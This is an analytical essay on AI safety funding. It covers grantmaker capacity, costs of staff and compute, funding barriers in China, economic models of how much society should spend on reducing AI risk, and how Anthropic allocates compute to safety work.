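### Grantmakers' time

Someone has to find and assess a project before a donor can pay for it. Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient, wrote when it was still called Open Philanthropy that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical grants too much for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire people with the right skills. He added that when the team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to start.

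Few excellent projects were waiting for review, so an extra reader would not have been enough. His account therefore supports the recruiting grantmaker's reply that much of the work is helping to create projects.

Coefficient has since tripled its technical team in about a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work 12 days after the first conversation. In September 2026 it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact and said it was hiring aggressively, yet Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October. Coefficient may have just finished a round of hiring, or it may be unable to train new people any faster. Either way, it doesn't seem short of money for salaries.

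The review repeats an estimate that 30 to 60 people work as AI safety grantmakers. If donors give $1.85 billion in 2026, each grantmaker will be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million. But the amount one person can handle varies widely. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, or about $23 million each. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has roughly one full-time employee, and the lower estimate of its 2026 giving is at least $25 million. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200.

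This range suggests that grantmaker time limits how much money a funder can give at its chosen standard of scrutiny. A funder can give more by checking less, making larger grants, or letting others decide, but all three have drawbacks. Making larger grants favours large organisations, because a $160 million grant, like the one Coefficient made to the new research organisation Resolution, takes more work than a $100,000 grant but surely not 1,600 times as much. Letting others decide helps small projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, and Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot in September.

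Better procedures can do as much good as more money. One of the fund's recommenders in 2026 complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that its process was slow and unpleasant for everyone, and guessed that its decisions captured "probably over half" of the value that a better system would get from the same budget. If the true figure was 60 percent, fixing the process would have done as much good as adding at least $42 million to the roughly $63 million that the fund's main round recommended. The recommender's guess is one person's impression, and nobody has measured the loss, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the gap in the grantmaking.ai round.

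### What higher salaries and more compute can buy

Coefficient's announcement, which encourages higher salaries and larger compute budgets, gives no figures on how many extra people a raise brings in. The cost per extra person can be far higher than the advertised salary. Suppose a laboratory pays ten researchers $250,000 each and needs to offer $350,000 to attract two more from AI companies. If it has to pay its existing staff the same, hiring the two adds $700,000 in salaries and $1 million in raises, or $850,000 per recruit. A donor who budgets $350,000 per recruit would cover less than half of that. The raises aren't wasted, though, if some of the ten would otherwise have left.

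The benefit depends on whom the laboratory hires. The table below uses invented values, measured in units of expected harm reduction per year, as in the earlier $10 million example.

| Recruit's previous job | Value of new work | Value of safety work given up | Net gain | Cost per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another safety nonprofit | 10 | 9 | 1 | $850,000 |
| Safety team at an AI company | 10 | 7 | 3 | $283,000 |
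| Capability team at an AI company | 8 | 0 | 8 | $106,000 |
| Software job outside AI | 6 | 2 (a supervisor's time) | 4 | $213,000 |

The nonprofit researcher is as good at the new job as anyone but is the worst hire for the field. A director will usually prefer that researcher anyway, because the laboratory gets all 10 units and doesn't bear the loss at the other nonprofit. If many laboratories do the same, salaries rise and the amount of research hardly changes. Donors who fund several laboratories are better placed to notice this, since they fund both the one that gains a researcher and the one that loses them.

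In practice, employers replace the people they lose, so the effect of a move depends on whether the chain of replacements ends with someone new entering the field. If the AI company fills the empty post on its safety team with an equally good engineer from outside the field, the field loses little. If it hires from a nonprofit, the nonprofit has the vacancy instead. The company can also replace a capability researcher, so hiring one away may slow it less than it appears to, or not at all.

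Coefficient thinks many people at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. That may be right, especially for capability staff or for safety staff whose employers won't pursue their ideas, but the estimate should subtract the value of their previous work. The same subtraction applies when funders hire grantmakers. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, lost the leader of its AI safety programme to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and in November its site listed no successor. It also had not announced the winners it was due to name that summer for two of its calls for proposals, although nothing shows that his departure caused the delay. One grantmaker told the review's author that moving a senior safety researcher into grantmaking usually loses so much research that it may not be worthwhile.

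Higher pay seems most promising for jobs that can be filled by people whose other work would be least valuable to the field. Research fellowships produce thousands of graduates, and laboratories can't supervise most of them. The field loses little research if one of those graduates is persuaded to become a programme manager instead. That graduate won't be ready to head operations at once, but might be within a few years.

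Compute is easier to obtain than staff. A nonprofit or university group can rent chips within days. This leaves almost as much compute for other safety researchers, since $10 million of rented compute is less than 0.002 percent of the $600 billion that analysts expected American companies to invest in AI in 2026. An academic with a good experiment but no chips is probably the clearest case where money can buy what is missing. It is unclear how many such academics there are. Kairos and Constellation list a shared compute fund among the projects they would like someone to try, and part of the work would be finding out whether outside researchers need their own cluster.

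Extra compute stops helping once nobody has time to use it. Suppose a team of four can each make good use of $200,000 of compute a year and has $300,000 in total. Another $500,000 would be well spent, but $500,000 more after that would add almost nothing until the team hired someone. AI agents that write code and run experiments could raise that limit by letting each researcher supervise more work. MATS's interviewees reported that experienced engineers get much more out of such tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. More compute may therefore reduce the need for junior staff while making senior staff even more valuable.

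Some inputs aren't for sale to outsiders. Putting safety methods into a commercial model means reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, nobody outside the leading companies can study this work. A donor can pay for an outside team's chips, but only the company can give that team access to its production systems.

### When rules block the money

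Institutional rules block some grants even when donors are free to give. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed the difficulty of granting to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. The chief executive of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process acknowledged that the organisation had not gone ahead with some applications its own evaluators wanted to fund. A safety fund set up by the data company Mercor pays only institutions in the United States and Britain, so a good independent researcher in Nairobi can't apply. Donors with looser rules can often fund such work, so for them the shortfall is a real funding gap.

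Independent safety research in China is harder to help. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argues that it is limited mainly by resources rather than ideology, and that independent groups have "basically no money". The writer met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, but their only options were a poorly funded PhD track and a handful of jobs. In San Francisco or London, the same interest can lead to a well-paid career.

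A lack of rich people doesn't explain this. China has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, and the United States has 989 worth $8.4 trillion, less than four times as much. Yet Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, about 27 times the $21 billion that Chinese charities received. Companies supplied 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

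Two laws passed in 2016 help keep it that way. The Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and steers it towards purposes the state already approves of. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that in the following years many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad to getting the same share at home. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks.

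The Chinese state pays for some safety research. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. But it also develops its own models, as does the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so safety competes with capability research for staff and money at both. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people who already work elsewhere, set up without its own budget or staff. Young researchers with unfashionable ideas have few places to pursue them.

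On this account, the next dollar could buy the time of capable people, and nobody else is likely to pay for it. The evidence is thinner on whether the work would be good enough, because ChinaTalk relies on personal experience and private conversations and doesn't name any stalled projects. If the account is right, the gap is real, but a foreign donor can fill only a small part of it. ChinaTalk estimates that one or two Chinese billionaires could finance a sizeable field if they found a form of giving that the authorities accept.

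A foreign donor's realistic options are therefore to fund approved partners inside China or to fund work on the same problems outside it. Astralis Foundation names China as part of its focus, and Manifund lists an AI safety hub in Singapore among the foundation's grantees.

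## Estimating how much society should spend

The grantmaking.ai round left at most about $4 million of endorsed projects unfunded. Economists who have estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI risk put the figure in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures can both be right because the economists estimate how much consumption people would give up for a lower chance of dying, without considering which organisations exist or who would fund them.

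### The cost-benefit condition

A society should keep spending until the last dollar's cut in risk is worth exactly the dollar of consumption that people gave up for it. As a formula:

N × V × r(S) = 1

N is the number of people whose lives count, V is the value of a statistical life, and S is total spending. The term r(S) is how much one more dollar lowers each person's probability of death when society already spends S. It falls as S rises, because society funds the best projects first. If N × V × r(0) is less than 1, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero.

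The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists infer such figures from surveys or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. American agencies use about $10 million or a little more.

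If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 a person. For the 330 million people in the United States, that is $3.3 trillion, or $330 billion a year for ten years, and the annual amount is about 1 percent of GDP. If the same spending is a tenth as effective, the cut is worth $1,000 a person, or $330 billion in total, and if the spending has no effect, it is worth nothing, however large the risk.

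These sums are the most the country should pay for each cut. The best amount to spend also depends on how quickly returns fall, as in this invented example.

| Spending | Cut in each person's risk | Worth | Worth if a tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 billion | 0.05 points | $1,650 billion | $165 billion |
| Second $200 billion | 0.03 points | $990 billion | $99 billion |
| Third $200 billion | 0.015 points | $495 billion | $50 billion |
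| Fourth $200 billion | 0.005 points | $165 billion | $17 billion |

Spending the whole $800 billion yields benefits worth $3.3 trillion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. The best total is still $600 billion, because the fourth slice costs $35 billion more than it returns. If the spending is a tenth as effective, no slice covers its cost, and the best total drops to zero rather than to $60 billion. A smaller first slice might still be worth its cost if the best projects are much better than the rest.

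### Jones's model

The best-known estimate comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The risk strikes at the end of a period of about ten years, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of their life. Gan counts this among the growth models that trade safety against consumption. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

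s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, values that Jones considers plausible lower bounds, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

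Jones got the idea from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If people gave up that much over a 0.3 percent risk, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be justified for a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large. He grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4 percent to be the right amount. The two cases also differ because staying at home gave people some protection straight away, while a research programme may produce nothing.

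For the main results, Jones replaces the fixed η with a curve. He assumes that extinction risk is 1 percent with no spending and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, bringing the total down to 0.75 percent, and each further year's GDP would halve the removable risk that remained. He varies these assumptions widely. The baseline puts no value on future generations.

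With these values, Jones found that the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the extinction risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent and varying how much of that risk spending could remove, how effective the spending was, the value of life and the length of the period. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

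In 33 percent of the runs, the best spending was zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years in the period, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Making the spending a fifth as effective lowers this to 0.6, and cutting the initial risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers it to 0.3.

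### A problem with the units

Jones's spending shares appear much too high, judging by his own numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. He values removing all the removable risk at about 0.6 years' GDP, and the spending removes only two-thirds of it, so the benefit is worth about 0.4 years' GDP.

The cause seems to be that the model's risk reduction reflects ten years of spending, but its cost includes only one year's sacrifice. Jones's introduction avoids this by spreading a willingness to pay of a little over one year's income across 10 to 20 years, which gives 5 to 10 percent a year. The table shows the results when the cost includes every year's sacrifice and everything else in the March 2025 draft stays the same.

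| Case | Best share of GDP a year, as published | After charging for every year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 (narrowly) |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | about 5% |

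In the corrected baseline, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. A rough recalculation suggests that some spending would be justified in about 15 percent of the simulations, instead of two-thirds. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

A result from computer security gives a separate check. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to controls on AI agents, and the same limit holds for Jones's curve. If the removable loss is worth 0.6 years of GDP, optimal spending totals at most 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

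The correction doesn't show that society should spend nothing, because the curve assumes that the first dollars achieve little more than later ones. On that curve, ten years of donations at the 2026 rate of roughly $1.85 billion a year would remove about 0.04 percent of the removable risk. That seems too pessimistic for a young field, though nobody has measured it.

Jones's simpler formula, with its fixed η, makes early dollars far more productive. Dividing its answer by ten, to account for spending in every year, gives 0.18 percent of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so 0.18 percent is about $56 billion a year, or 30 times what the donors in the earlier table expect to give in 2026. If η is a tenth as large, the answer is $5.6 billion, and if it is a hundredth as large, the answer is less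 than donors already give. The claim that society spends far too little therefore depends on the value of η, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Other models produce even larger figures by leaving out how effective the spending would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates what people would pay to escape the risk. Faced with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1 percent chance of losing control of AI and dying out 50 years later, people would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid both. This assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety could be worth and can't serve as a budget.

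### The case from ordinary government rules

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a set of measures that would reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes the tests that American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85 percent.

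They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
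4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

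Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending more on preventing catastrophes, partly for political reasons. Some philosophers defend such spending by pointing to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and that still supports spending much more than governments' current level.

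The calculation is a limited guide to spending on AI safety research because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The whole package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. Ten billion dollars over a decade is $1 billion a year, which is less than donors expect to give in 2026. If we accept the argument as it stands, we have a good reason to want governments to pay, but it doesn't show that the field needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

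Shulman and Thornley also assume far more effective spending than Jones does. On his curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.004 points, whereas they assume 0.1. Part of the difference may come from scope, since they can choose the cheapest ways to reduce three different dangers. But it also reflects how little evidence either paper has for its estimate.

### Objections and replies

**The effectiveness of research is unknown.** A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* doubts that past efforts other than fieldbuilding have done more good than harm. Shulman and Thornley claim that if there were a huge number of worlds like this one, their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, which they call a low bar.

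The bar is much lower for the AI part alone. At their cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Nobody can tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-a-million chance by intuition, so the fact that many people will feel sure the spending meets this bar is weak evidence that it does. The reply does succeed against anyone who thinks uncertainty alone is a reason to spend nothing. A programme with a 10 percent chance of working as hoped and a 90 percent chance of doing nothing has an expected value of a tenth of what was hoped for, which may still exceed the cost.

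**Risk estimates are subjective.** No global catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording produced implausibly large changes in AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey. But they argue that the estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as they are above some low value. Jones similarly uses a low estimate of 1 percent, although the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 researchers was 5 or 10 percent.

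The size of the risk limits how much spending can reduce it. Someone who puts the risk over the next decade at 0.05 percent can't accept that any programme would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts it at 5 percent, the same cut would remove only a fiftieth of the risk. So people who disagree about the risk will often disagree about whether the spending is worthwhile, even if they agree about how good the research is.

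Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that standard calculations counting future people overstate the value of cutting risk because they make three mistakes.

Some researchers treat a cut in total existential risk over all future time as if it were small. Nick Bostrom, for example, valued a cut of a millionth of a percentage point by assuming that humanity could last a billion years. Thorstad points out that even that small a chance of surviving that long requires the risk in each century to fall to about 1.6 in a million. Today's spending can reduce the risk in this century, but it probably can't do much about the risk a thousand centuries from now.

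These estimates ignore other dangers. People saved from a pandemic may later die in a nuclear war, which lowers the value of saving them. Thorstad reworked an estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the programme helps only in this century, it rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

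They also assume an enormous future population. Fertility is falling almost everywhere, and in one projection that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that believing the risk of extinction is high can weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, a humanity that survives this century can expect about five more, so halving this century's risk adds 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 centuries on average. If the risk is 2 percent, survivors can expect about 50 more centuries, and halving this century's risk also adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 centuries. The result changes if today's danger is temporary, because survivors would then have a long and safe future.

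A commenter on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* objected that Thorstad disputes assumptions about future risk and population, not the moral mathematics. That seems right, but the assumptions still matter to anyone who relies on the calculations. A better reply to Thorstad here is that Shulman and Thornley's argument, like Jones's baseline, doesn't depend on distant generations. If only people alive today count, halving a 20 percent risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2 percent risk.

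The correction to Jones's model somewhat weakens this reply, because spending is still warranted only in the case in the table that counts a future generation. But that generation is the same size as today's population, which is well within Thorstad's 20 to 30 billion.

**Other public goods may return more per dollar.** Passing a cost-benefit test shows that spending is better than leaving the money with taxpayers, but not that it is better than spending on vaccines or safer roads. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is an excellent price for a government willing to pay $7 million to save one of its citizens. But it is about 18 times the $4,500 that GiveWell estimated for saving a life through global health programs, according to *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*.

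The same post estimates a much lower cost for AI safety, at $375 per life saved. It starts from an old guess that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1 percent of AI risk, and assumes that the spending lasts 30 years and that the total risk is 10 percent. If the work were a tenth as effective, the cost would be $3,750, still slightly below GiveWell's figure, but at a twentieth it would be $7,500, which is above it. The guess was also made when the field was much smaller, and another $100 million probably achieves less now.

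Counting future people doesn't settle the comparison either. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden argue that smaller disasters can also reduce the population for many generations, so preventing them might be as valuable as preventing extinction. A government can still fund everything that passes the test by raising taxes or cutting programmes that fail it, but a donor with a fixed budget has to choose.

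### Why a large total is not a funding gap

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, treats the difference between his total and current spending as a shortfall. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means the field should have more than a thousand times as much money. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." Even if his published figures were correct, they would not show that today's safety organisations could use that much.

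Society's spending on reducing risk includes more than research funding. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was lost output, and little of it funded laboratories. The equivalent for AI could include delaying a profitable model or running data centres under tighter security. Jones also suggests taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. Such a tax would also reduce chip use, and the lost output would be part of what society spends on safety.

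The models also assume that safety increases smoothly with spending, with no limit on how fast the field can grow. One percent of American GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, including their compute, while the field employs a few thousand. It could not hire and supervise that many in a year, so most of the money would achieve less than the models assume.

Suppose the best long-run total were $56 billion a year and organisations could double their useful spending every year from $1.85 billion. They would need five years to reach that total, half of the decade in Jones's baseline. In the first year they could use about $1.85 billion more, but they could not usefully spend the remaining $52 billion or so.

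## How AI companies divide money, staff and compute

When an AI company is short of chips, it must lose either sales or time to do more safety research. Gan asks whether the company loses less by taking the compute from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on how the company uses its chips today.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus allows rough estimates of how the company divides its resources. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks this spending down, and the last two rows are the publication's own estimates.

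| Use | Spending, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | at most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Safety research is somewhere in the last row. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

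In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development during the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. This work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

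The 6 percent figure excludes compute used to serve customers. If research and development take between 66 and 73 percent of all compute, safety gets 4 percent of the total or slightly more. The true share may be lower, because some of Anthropic's internal use of Claude isn't research.

Anthropic also reported that 12 percent of the research compute that AI agents directed went to safety. The total behind the 6 percent figure includes the agents' work, so the two figures can't be added. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. Reading the 12 percent as a share of all compute would overstate the company's safety share about threefold.

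One week is a short sample, because safety work can come in bursts. Suppose a company uses 4 percent of its research compute for safety for ten weeks, then 16 percent for the two weeks before a release. The average over the twelve weeks is 6 percent, but a one-week sample would show either 4 or 16 percent.

The share of compute used for safety is also a poor measure of the effort put into it. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, so safety may take up a larger share of its researchers' time than of its compute. Ten people studying a model's internals could use less compute in a year than one training run uses in a day.

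Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements. A fair comparison with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would need the same denominator, a similar period and the same rule for mixed work. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Anthropic currently classifies its own work but plans to let outside evaluators monitor the results.

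### What doubling the share would cost

Six percent of the $5.93 billion in the table is about $360 million for the half-year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $710 million a year on compute for safety, not counting salaries, if the July week was typical and everything in that row counts as research and development. All the donors counted earlier expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in total in 2026.

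If Anthropic had doubled its safety compute by diverting another $360 million of compute from paying customers, it would have lost about $2.4 billion in sales. This assumes the average return on its customer compute, which was nearly $7 per dollar ($16.3 billion in revenue from at most $2.38 billion of compute). The estimate is probably too high, because a company short of chips would drop its least profitable customers first. Anthropic can also limit the loss by buying short-term compute at a higher price, when it is available.

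If the company had taken the same chips from capability research, that research's share of research compute would have fallen from 94 to 88 percent. Under Gan's assumed elasticity of one half, progress would have slowed by about 3 percent, and the company would have been about six days behind at the end of the half-year.

Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. If better models caused all of that growth, a six-day delay would cost about $400 million a quarter. At that level of revenue, the company would have to stay six days behind for six quarters before the delay cost as much as the lost sales, or for less time if revenue kept growing. So taking resources from capability research looks cheaper for a temporary increase in safety work. The comparison is less clear for a permanent increase, because the company would fall another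 six days behind every half-year.

Gan compares the two sources differently, by the services customers lose for each unit of risk removed. In his model, customers lose less when the source is capability research, provided that research takes more than about 64 percent of a company's compute. This holds even if customers could use all the chips the research eventually frees. He puts one company, evidently Anthropic, above that threshold because at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research itself. Subtracting the highest estimate for free users, and then 6 percent of the rest for safety, leaves about 62 percent, so Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold.

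Long contracts will change the cost of safety research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. The company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It can't cancel most of the contracts at will. If demand stalled, safety teams could use the idle chips at little cost, but Anthropic would also be under pressure to cut salaries. If demand kept growing, each chip used for safety would cost the company more in lost sales.

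Staff are costly to move too. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Moving one researcher from a capability team to a safety team would cost much less than that average, but could easily cost more than the researcher's salary. AI agents may ease the shortage of staff. More than 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, almost six per employee. But agents need chips, so relying on them for more safety research makes compute a tighter limit.

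### Sorting safety work from capability work

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files reduces harm and makes the agent easier to sell. An interpretability tool that shows why a model hides its mistakes might also help engineers train a model that makes fewer mistakes.

When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule that would count any project that benefits capability at all as capability work.

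Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute. It uses 4 on work that helps only safety, 2 on work that helps mainly safety, 8 on work that helps safety and capability equally, and 86 on work that helps mainly or only capability. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic's rule would count the mainly-safety work as safety.

| Rule for mixed work | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work (Dean and Larsen) | 4% |
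| An equal benefit makes it capability work (Anthropic) | 6% |
| Half of the equal work counts as safety | 10% |
| All of the equal work counts as safety | 14% |

The company could more than triple its reported share without changing a single experiment.

The best rule for classifying work depends on what the figure is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or companies could use to slow AI development. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work escape the limit, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects. They also think it matters little how the rule treats work that uses hardly any compute. Both choices make sense for a limit on capability research, but someone judging whether safety research has enough resources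 would learn more if companies reported mixed work separately.

Counting chips is not enough to check how a company classifies its computing jobs. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company logs who ran each job, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

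Dean and Larsen think this basic version would fail if companies tried hard to get around it. With further measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent, which would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But if they mean 6 percent of a company's compute, the error could be bigger than Anthropic's whole safety share.

### Why a company may spend too little

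Khomyn argues that AI companies underspend on safety because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe they cause. That fraction can be tiny. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* cites reports that Anthropic could be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it lists. Suppose a safety project would lower the chance of a disaster that kills every American by one in a million. At $10 million a life, the project is worth $3.3 billion to Americans, but at most $2 million to Anthropic's shareholders as owners, because they can lose no more than the company's value. A company that cared only about its share price would reject the project if it cost $50 million.

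Executives and shareholders would die in such a disaster too, and many of them care about other people. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. Its seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't vote on their own to cut the safety budget. But the founders still have to win customers and pay for compute. After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

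Competition gives companies another reason to underspend on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: companies discount the future, others bear some of the danger, and each company wants to win. It credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) with showing that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts the industry towards speed. In their model, each company decides once how to divide its resources between speed and safety.

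The same mechanism appears in a simpler model with invented numbers:

1. The industry has 100 units of compute, shared equally among its companies. Each company puts some into speed and the rest into safety.
2. Each unit put into speed adds 1 to the industry's profits and 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's profits.
3. Each company keeps the profits from its own speed. If it puts x units into speed and the industry as a whole puts in X, its expected profit is x × (1 − 0.02X).
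4. One more unit of speed gains the company 1 − 0.02X and costs it 0.02x, because it puts the company's existing profits at greater risk. The company adds speed until the gain and the cost are equal.

A single company stops at 25 units, where another unit would gain it 0.5 and cost it 0.5. If two companies put in 12.5 units each, the total is the same, but another unit would gain either company 0.5 and cost it only 0.25, because the rival bears the rest of the cost. Both speed up until they reach about 16.7 units each. Their combined expected profit drops from 12.5 to 11.1, so the race leaves even the companies worse off.

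Now suppose new safety research halves the danger, so that each unit of speed adds only 1 percentage point of risk.

| Companies | Units put into speed, before | Units put into speed, after | Chance of catastrophe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67% |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 80% |

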